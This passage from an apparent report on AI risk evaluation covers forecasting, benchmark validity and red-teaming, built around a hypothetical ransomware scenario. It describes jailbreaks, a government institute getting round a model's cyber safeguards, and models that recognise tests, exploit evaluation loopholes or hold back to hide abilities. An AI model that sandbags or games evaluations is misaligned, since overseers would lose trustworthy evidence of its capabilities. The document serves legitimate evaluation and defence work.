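Suppose a country has 10,000 companies like the logistics firm in the ransomware scenario, and the police recorded successful attacks on 120 of them last year, a rate of 1.2%. If surveys suggest that half of victims don't report attacks, the actual rate is closer to 2.4%. If a new model lets criminals make 50% more attempts and doubles the share that succeed, the forecast for next year is 7.2%.

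The adjustments now account for more of the result than the count does, so the forecaster should show each one separately. Readers can then replace the doubling with their own figure, perhaps from a red-teaming exercise or an uplift study. They should also ask what tools last year's attackers had. If many already used an AI model, the adjustment should cover only the new model's advantage over the old one, or the forecast will count the old model's help twice.

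The choice of reference class can matter as much as the adjustments. A class of attacks on all companies provides plenty of data, but most of it is about firms unlike the target. There may be only three attacks on logistics firms of this size by groups of ten people, so one more or fewer would change the rate by a third. Forecasters often calculate both rates and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

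Past data may not exist for harms that a new technology makes possible. Samwald and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to such cases. When scientific data don't allow a complete assessment, they recommend that providers consider extrapolations of adoption rates and of research and development when identifying risks, so the lack of a base rate is not a reason to omit a risk.

### Asking experts and keeping score

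The quality of an expert forecast depends first on the wording of the question. "Will AI cause a major cyberattack soon?" cannot be settled, because people will disagree about what "cause", "major" and "soon" mean. A usable question specifies an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer, for example "Before 1 January 2028, will an EU government publicly attribute a cyberattack with damage above €1 billion to a group that used an AI agent for the break-in?"

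The organiser then asks each expert separately for a probability and the reasons behind it, so that the most senior person does not sway the others' answers. Experts may revise their forecasts after seeing the others' reasons, as in the Delphi procedure, where they do so in anonymous rounds. The organiser usually reports the median together with the spread, because a median of 5% can come from a panel that largely agrees or from one whose answers range from 0.1% to 20%.

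Once the deadline has passed, the organiser can score the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happened and 0.01 if it did not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 in both cases.

The score on a single question mostly reflects luck, so forecasters average their scores over many questions. If one in ten events happens, someone who gives each event a 10% chance averages 0.09, while someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25.

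Panels of AI experts have recently underestimated how fast models improve, at least on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, asked them to forecast the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Models had nearly reached the median forecast by May. They also exceeded the forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

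Forecasts from individuals and trend lines have also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts for 2026 that looked much too conservative after about a month. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, well below what METR later found for Anthropic.

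Another forecast concerned models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which matters because overseers often read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Researchers extrapolated data up to April 2026 and predicted that the time horizon for such problems could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their later estimate, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, was that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. They add that this figure is rough because Astra has nearly exhausted their tasks.

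On Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has, by contrast, moved later. The question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a video game, so models can improve quickly at programming without bringing the date closer. Benchmark forecasts that were too low therefore don't show that forecasts of broader change, or of harm, are too low by the same amount.

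Forecasters can also overreact to the latest result. Within weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. A provider that uses such forecasts should record when they were made and what evidence the forecasters had, and should avoid counting several reactions to the same report as independent opinions.

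### Why forecasts of disasters can hardly be scored

Forecasters can build a track record on benchmark questions because many outcomes arrive in a short time, but disasters are too rare for this. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a catastrophic attack at 1% and another at 5%. Over twenty years, the chance of no such attack is 0.99^20, or 82%, on the first estimate and 0.95^20, or 36%, on the second. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be consistent with both estimates, and would favour the lower one by a factor of only 2.3. Favouring it by a factor of 20 would take about 73 years without an attack, assuming the annual risk stayed constant.

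The Brier score is little help in judging experts who estimate the annual risk of an AI-assisted epidemic. In each year without one, an expert who said 1% scores 0.0001, one who said 5% scores 0.0025, and one who said 0% gets a perfect 0. If the true risk is 1%, the expert who said 0% will look best for most of a career. The experts' track records on other questions are only indirect evidence of their skill on this one.

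Providers can still test parts of such a forecast. An expert who expects a catastrophic attack presumably also expects earlier signs, such as a certain number of arrests, a particular result in an uplift study, or a model that can do a specific laboratory task by next summer. These predictions can be checked within a year or two, and an expert who repeatedly gets them wrong deserves less weight when forecasting the disaster itself. Accurate predictions of the early signs still don't test whether an attack will follow, because many attackers may acquire a capability and none may use it.

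### From a small test to millions of requests

Forecasting is also needed when a model already exists but will receive far more requests than anyone can test. Suppose a provider tries 1,000 representative prompts and none produces instructions for making a nerve agent. The provider can then be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of tests). Ten million similar requests could still produce up to about 30,000 failures.

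In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it leads to harm on any given attempt. This gives more information than recording only whether the prompt led to harm. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer even if the model has never given it. For broader kinds of behaviour, they can estimate the chance by sampling many answers to each prompt.

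The researchers then take the prompts with the highest probabilities and use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also applied to floods, to estimate how the maximum grows with the number of prompts. In their model, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor below one. Suppose that factor is two thirds and the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one in a billion chance of producing the harmful answer. The chance would then be one in a million for the worst of 10,000 prompts, one in 10,000 for the worst of 100,000, and about one in 460 for the worst of a million. The provider would have seen no failure in its test but would have good reason to expect one after release.

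Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict undesirable behaviour, including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A popular model can exceed that range within days, after which the provider has to assume that the same trend continues.

The method also assumes that the tested prompts resemble those the model will receive. This may hold for ordinary users for a while, but attackers choose their prompts deliberately. Someone who spends a week refining one request can find a prompt that a random sample of a million would miss. The forecast therefore suits accidental failures and casual misuse better than determined attacks. A provider should repeat it when the model, its safeguards or its users change.

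### Estimating when the next tier will be reached

The Code requires each provider to estimate when it will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Samwald and colleagues also let providers draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made jointly with other providers. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework containing the estimate within five business days of the framework being confirmed.

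Suppose a model reaches a provider's next tier for cyber offence when it can attack a medium-sized company without skilled help. The provider's best model has a 12-hour horizon on relevant tasks, and its specialists believe the tier corresponds to a horizon of about 160 hours. At the three doubling times, the provider's models would reach that horizon in 11, 16 and 24 months. Earlier dates deserve some weight because AI may be speeding up research, and so do later dates because results on real work are weaker. The provider might therefore report a 15% chance within six months, 50% within 16 months and 80% within two years. It should add that its weakest assumption is that a model with a 160-hour horizon could carry out such an attack, since no task in METR's January set was that long.

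Providers should prepare for the early end of the forecast range. If stronger safeguards take eight months to build, a provider that starts eight months before the median date has a substantial chance of having the model before the safeguards are ready. Providers also need to revise the estimate more often than every 12 months, the longest interval the Code allows between framework reviews, because a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold in that time.

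Public evaluations by outside assessors show how a trend can support or fail to support such an estimate. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 75 to 350 minutes, described the result as on-trend, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. The whole interval lay within the range of METR's tasks and far below the level of concern, so even a large error would not have changed the conclusion. This reasoning was much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol.

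People also need to be able to tell when a forecast's tier has been crossed. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report on Anthropic alongside the company's safety policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. If a provider set its tier at twice the earlier pace, which falls within that range, its experts could disagree about whether the tier had already been crossed. The provider would have to specify the index, the baseline period and the amount of evidence needed to establish a crossing before a forecast of the date could be right or wrong.

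## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

A forecast can help a provider decide when to look for a dangerous ability, but once the model exists, someone has to measure that ability. For the break-in step of the ransomware scenario, a benchmark gives a single score, the percentage of known flaws that the model exploits. The score's value as evidence depends on how the evaluators chose the tasks, how they scored the answers and what software they ran the model in.

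### Building and running a benchmark

SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each task consists of a problem report from one of these projects and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. The reference answer is the fix that the project's programmers adopted. To score a model's attempt, evaluators run two groups of automatic tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. The model doesn't see the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

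Few benchmarks get this much care. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Of these benchmarks, 43% had at least some new tasks written by hand, 43% reused material from earlier benchmarks, and 31% had tasks generated by a language model. Reusing tasks saves work, but the old tasks may not suit the new purpose. For example, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

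The most common scoring rule is an exact match with the reference answer, which 81% of the benchmarks use at least in part. This takes few resources and leaves no room for opinion, but it works only for short answers. In 17% of the benchmarks, a language model acts as judge, which makes it possible to mark free text but may add errors of its own.

Evaluators also need a harness, the software that gives the model each task and the tools to do it, determines what it can remember between steps and stops it when the budget runs out. Finally, a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks, but only 32% of the benchmarks include a human comparison. In the ransomware scenario, the useful comparison would be with someone who has the group's skills and the hacking tools already on the market.

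Once a benchmark has been built, adding another model to the comparison takes little work. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and published the answers, so anyone can recalculate the results. That would hardly be possible with red-teaming, because a second tester would try different things. Outsiders can also inspect and dispute a benchmark's tasks if they are public.

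### Sampling error

Another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much scores vary from one such set of tasks to another. If a model solves a proportion p of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose one model solves 60% of 200 tasks and another solves 66%. The first score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 percentage points, and the second 3.3. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.8 points. The 6-point gap is only 1.25 times its standard error. Two equally able models would differ by at least 6 points in about one comparison in five, so these scores do not show that the second model is better.

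An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap between scores of 60% and 66%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.34)/0.06² tasks, or about 1,000 per model. Comparing the models task by task requires fewer tasks, because both will pass or fail many of the same ones. If 11% of the tasks are solved only by the better model and 5% only by the other, the gap is still 6 points, but about 350 tasks are enough.

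Small benchmarks are therefore risky triggers for decisions. In the ransomware scenario, one possible rule was to restrict the model if it exploits more than 20 of 40 flaws. A model that can exploit exactly half of all such flaws would exceed that limit 44% of the time, and a model that can exploit 60% would stay within it 13% of the time. Lowering the limit to 16 flaws would cut that 13% to about 1%, but the provider would then restrict more models that are below the level of concern.

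The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and a random sample of the kind of task that matters, but usually neither is true. Several tasks from the same software project may all depend on knowing that project, so 500 tasks can provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. According to Bean and colleagues, only 17% of benchmarks use any random sampling, and only 16% report uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Even a correct standard error covers only the error from sampling tasks. If a tenth of the tasks have wrong reference answers, adding more tasks of the same quality will shrink the standard error without correcting the score.

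### What low and high scores support

A low score shows that a model cannot do a dangerous task only if the evaluators fully elicited the model's ability and the test tasks are no harder than the real-world step they represent. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a model exploits only 4 of 40 flaws, but one of the four is in a program that thousands of companies run. That one exploit is enough for a ransomware group, because it can choose victims that run the program. The provider should therefore check which tasks the model solved before treating a score of 10% as reassuring.

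Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that holds back because it recognises a test gets the same low score as one that lacks the ability.

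A high score is evidence that the model can do these tasks, provided that it got the score without cheating. It does not show that the model will cause harm, which also depends on the defenders and on whether criminals choose to use the model. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) says that benchmarks measure first-order effects, meaning a system's immediate output. Second-order effects are what follows when people act on that output, and researchers have to observe people using the system to study them.

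A high score on a dangerous task is enough reason to test further or prepare safeguards, even if its real-world meaning is unclear. A provider that wants to use a low score to justify releasing a model also needs a record of the attempts to elicit the capability and a comparison of the tasks with the real-world step they represent.

### Faulty tasks

Some low scores result from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the automatic tests accepted only solutions with particular details that were missing from the task description. For instance, the tests for one task use a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that names the function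 differently fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description had left out.

About 82 of the full set of 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left 19% unsolved, so faults in the benchmark may explain much of what looked like model limitations. The audit provides less evidence about faults that raise scores, because it examined only tasks that a model often failed. That sample would rarely have included a task with tests so lenient that a half-finished solution passes.

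OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision classed 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken, while engineers in a parallel review classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This lower estimate is compatible with OpenAI's figures, since a task with overly lenient tests is broken but easy to pass.

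The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. The agents' review considered 531 tasks sound, so the models must have passed at least 56 that it considered broken. The review found overly lenient tests in only about 30 tasks, so in other cases the models probably guessed or remembered requirements that the task omitted.

Benchmarks written by experts can also contain such errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The corrected set has 338 problems. Anyone comparing an older FrontierMath score with a newer one should check that both come from the same version.

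A provider cannot audit every benchmark this thoroughly, but it can read a sample of the model's failures to find tests that reject good answers, and a sample of its successes to find shortcuts.

### The software around the model

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules it has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a second one, the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. The adapter run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

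The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had complained about the same benchmark in July. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and condensed old context instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

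Both sides have a point because they want the score for different purposes. To rank models from several companies, evaluators need to use the same harness for every model. To find out how much a model could help a criminal, they need the best harness a criminal could obtain. A score of 7.8% would have been badly misleading as evidence that the model could not learn unfamiliar environments. A provider can test a model with both harnesses and report both scores.

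Comparisons can mislead when they mix scores from different harnesses. TNW notes that many outlets, including its own, did this when they set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Leaked answers and saturation

Anyone can inspect public tasks, but the tasks can also end up in a model's training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

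To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. The three were a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for such hints.

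Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

How much a leaked answer matters depends on what the score is used to show. In the ransomware scenario, the group exploits a flaw that is already public, so a model that has memorized a published attack is as useful to the group as one that works the attack out. The score becomes misleading when the provider also uses it to judge how the model would handle an unpublished flaw. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers keep some tasks secret and test for leaks. A much higher score on the public tasks than on the secret ones would suggest a leak.

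A benchmark can rule out leaked answers by using questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each within a fixed budget, and the problems are stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This method is harder to use for dangerous abilities, because a similar benchmark for cyberattacks would require models to find unknown flaws in real software, and every success would create a new risk.

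Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and scores on it had reached 99.9% by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which Sol had scored 78.5%, according to the blogger Willison.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer tell them apart. This is a problem for the Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires the new model's score to be equal or lower. If a provider relied on ExploitBench, a successor to Astra would always meet this condition, because it could not score above 100% however much better it became at attacking networks. The provider would need a harder benchmark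 on which the earlier model still fails a good share of the tasks. But a benchmark too hard for any model to begin to solve gives no warning of gradual progress.

### Whether the label fits

Even a sound, secret and unsaturated benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. Researchers call the degree to which a test measures the intended concept its construct validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from academic conferences up to 2024, which leaves out most tests that companies develop for themselves. They found that 78% of the benchmarks define the concept they are meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% of the benchmarks come with evidence that their tasks are a valid measure.

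Desai and colleagues used data to check whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks of different things should agree less. After removing eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, the researchers compared the rankings on the remaining 48. Benchmarks of reasoning agreed with benchmarks of knowledge about as well as with each other, so the two labels may not stand for separate abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. For refusal of harmful requests, bias and the detection of unsafe content, some pairs ranked models in unrelated or opposite orders.

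A benchmark's results can depend more on its format than on its subject. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A multiple-choice benchmark of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which the model writes a full answer.

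In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a provider may present an improvement in reasoning as a reduction in discrimination.

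The safety benchmarks may still be sound even if they agree only weakly with one another. Bias may consist of several largely unrelated tendencies, and each benchmark could be a fair measure of one of them. Either way, a provider cannot report one such score as the overall level of bias or safety, and has to name the behaviour it tested.

### How well common benchmarks cover the Code's risks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined which of the Code's concerns the usual benchmarks address. The researchers took 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks, five of which appear often in companies' public reports, and had a language model assign each question to the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. They then grouped these under the four specified risks, and a question could count towards more than one risk.

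| Specified risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions closest to the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber ability |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

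The first row shows how a coverage figure can mislead. Nearly all of the 171,846 questions concern false statements or bias, and many are ordinary exam questions that the researchers counted because a wrong answer is a false statement. A model's score on a history exam is very weak evidence of whether it can persuade a voter or a minister over a long conversation. Likewise, most of the questions under loss of control test knowledge of ethical theories.

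Some of the classifications also look doubtful. Of the 2,500 expert-written questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, 1,852 are classified under a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Prandi and colleagues infer from this that the benchmark's designers gave the issue high priority, but an error by the classifying model seems more likely, since the same number appears under the tendency to make false statements. Without those questions, the share for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would fall from 1.7% to 0.8%. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts in a sample of 597 questions, though such a sample would contain few questions from the rare categories.

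The zeros in the last row hold only for these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out programming tests and specialised ones, such as the cybersecurity benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used, and they acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations. Some of these other tests may cover loss of control, but the results show that a provider could report tens of thousands of answered questions and still have almost no evidence on three of the four risks.

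### The case for safety benchmarks

Benchmarks aimed directly at harmful behaviour might fill some of these gaps. Vanschoren argues for them in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The study gives his opinion, not the Commission's, and refers to the third draft of the Code.

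Vanschoren distinguishes a model's ability from its risk. A very capable model may be well behaved, while one somewhat behind the frontier may readily help with a cyberattack, and a test of general ability would miss the second model's risk. He therefore proposes two triggers for treating a model as one with systemic risk: high general capability, and harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks reveal. He calls the second trigger a "propensity filter". He would limit the cost of testing by giving most models only a cheap first screening.

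Safety benchmarks appeal to regulators because a harmful answer to a test question is direct evidence, whereas general ability is only indirect evidence of what a model might do. AILuminate, a set of safety benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and keeps some of its prompts private to prevent gaming. Vanschoren reports that many models fail on more than 10% of its prompts.

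The proposal only partly fits the AI Act. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so bad behaviour in a weak model would not qualify by itself. However, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it may take benchmarks into account. Safety benchmarks would be most useful in those decisions, for models close to the frontier.

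Choosing which benchmarks should form the filter is harder. Vanschoren's examples include tests of offensive cyber skill and METR's time horizon, which both measure capability more than propensity. If benchmarks with the same safety label rank models differently, as Desai and colleagues found, a model could pass or fail depending on which one the regulator chose. The regulator would have to specify the behaviour first and then show that the benchmark measures it.

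Vanschoren also describes safety benchmarks as immature, especially those for manipulation and loss of control, and warns that tasks written by models can be unreliable. Common standards are lacking, and he suggests updating safety benchmarks every six months, as has been proposed for capability benchmarks. He accepts that no fixed list of prompts can anticipate every harmful interaction and that skilled adversaries may get around it, so he considers red-teaming by human experts indispensable.

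## Red-teaming as a search for failures

In step 4 of the ransomware scenario, the group wants the model to adapt ransomware, and the provider has trained the model to refuse. Red-teamers test these refusals by looking for ways around them, as a criminal would. Their findings depend on who they are, how long they search and which version of the model they can use, so the design of the exercise limits what its result can prove.

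### Running an exercise

The organiser starts by describing the adversary's aim, skill, access and time. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team and advise starting from a possible harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it. In the ransomware scenario, the aim is a working version that common security software misses. The testers would have the skills of the ten-person group, an ordinary paid account and two days. If elite specialists succeeded after two months, the provider would learn little about what this group could do.

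Red-teamers can pose as ordinary users as well as attackers. Microsoft's testers, for example, played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it. That seems right for bad advice on self-harm, but not for weapon instructions, where the attacker is the danger.

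The organiser then decides which version of the model to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the options. A version without safeguards gives early information about dangerous abilities, but is often harder to use and doesn't behave like the product. A version with all its safeguards shows which risks remain. Testing after release also covers account bans and other enforcement, but by then the public has the model. For step 4, the provider would test an unprotected version first. If that version can't adapt ransomware even with good elicitation, the refusals matter much less.

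Developers choose red-teamers according to which questions about a model are still open. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. A company's own staff can start early and suggest where to look, while outsiders bring specialist knowledge and have less of a stake in a good result. Testers looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while those checking a known threat get a defined adversary and a fixed format for reporting findings.

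Testers record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for the rating. Anyone who later wants to estimate a success rate also needs the failed attempts, the hours worked and the exact model version and settings. A working attack that leaks can help criminals, so the organiser has to restrict who can read the record.

Someone must then judge how serious each finding is. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can recognise hate speech well enough but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they relied on specialists. In step 4, a specialist would run the code on an isolated machine, since a model can produce something that looks like ransomware but does nothing. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging findings to get harder, because people need more knowledge to assess the output of more capable models.

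Finally, the provider fixes the weakness and the testers attack again. Microsoft ran several such rounds on its Phi-3 models. Repeated testing is necessary because a fix can introduce new weaknesses and each result applies only to the version tested. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way around the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

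### Experts, automated search and public competitions

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it is supposed to refuse. Organisers can use specialists, software or members of the public to look for jailbreaks, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest combining these approaches.

| Searchers | What they find best | Main costs | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Serious failures that take special knowledge to provoke or recognise | Scarce people's time, preparation, protection of sensitive findings | Failures outside their own field, language or culture |
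| Automated search | Many variants of known attacks, and how often each one works | Computing time, and people to check the results | New kinds of harm, and answers that an automatic judge cannot assess |
| Public competition | Unexpected uses, and failures in many languages and cultures | Organisation, prizes, rules and care for participants | Attacks that need rare skills or are too dangerous to invite |

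Experts are particularly useful when nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would contain. Testers of GPT-4o's speech function found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A provider could have tested a long list of harmful requests and missed this failure, because it didn't depend on a harmful request. OpenAI used the testers' data to build both a safeguard and a repeatable test. But expert exercises take so much time and money that smaller organisations may not be able to run them at scale.

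Automated search also becomes expensive at the frontier. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics chip to look for jailbreaks that work across many requests. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost over $1.4 million. But the software can run day and night and repeat an attack often enough to estimate how reliably it works.

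More computation doesn't always make an attack more realistic. Some automated methods construct inputs using a model's internal calculations, which outsiders can rarely access in commercial models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple manual techniques often work just as well, and note that real attackers tend to prefer them. An automated search that finds no failures after a million attempts may still have missed one that a patient person would soon find by hand.

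Members of the public can take part in a red-teaming competition without experience in attacking models, and they may use a product in ways its designers never considered. A large competition can also subject many models to similar attacks. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' resistance to attack in one competition with their scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions. The benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a provider should not assume that a more capable model will be safer. Competitions are a poor choice for the gravest risks, because inviting thousands of strangers to extract instructions for a biological weapon creates part of the danger that the exercise is meant to prevent.

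### What success and failure prove

One confirmed success proves that the version tested can fail, but does not show how often the attack works or which similar attacks would work. Testers have to repeat the prompt many times to estimate its success rate, and vary it to find out which similar attacks work.

A search without success is much weaker evidence, since the model may be robust or the testers may have searched badly. In one special case, statistics give a limit. Suppose testers make n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

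(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 0.3% limit for 1,000 prompts in the section on forecasting comes from it. After 300 attempts without a success, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

Red-teaming rarely meets the conditions. The attempts are seldom independent, because a tester usually has a few ideas and tries each in several forms. If 300 attempts consist of ten ideas with 30 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of a bad idea fail together, the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is about 26%.

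The attempts are also not a random sample of what attackers will do. Suppose one method in 10,000 works. A random sample of 300 methods would contain no working method 97% of the time, and testers using the rule of three would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of methods work. But once someone posts the working method on a forum, most attackers will use it and most of them will succeed. The 1% limit applies only to the mix of methods the testers tried, and attackers can change that mix.

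Even where the limit holds, 1% may be too high. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day and one in 10,000 asks for help with malicious code. At a success rate of 1%, the model would help ten times a day. A single attacker can also keep trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attacker who makes 392 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million independent attempts without a success. Only software could make that many, and its attempts would probably be too similar to count as independent.

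### Measuring how hard a model is to break

If determined experts eventually break every model, a provider learns little from a successful attack about whether its safeguards have improved. It learns more from how much effort the attack took. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this view from computer security, where defenders try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

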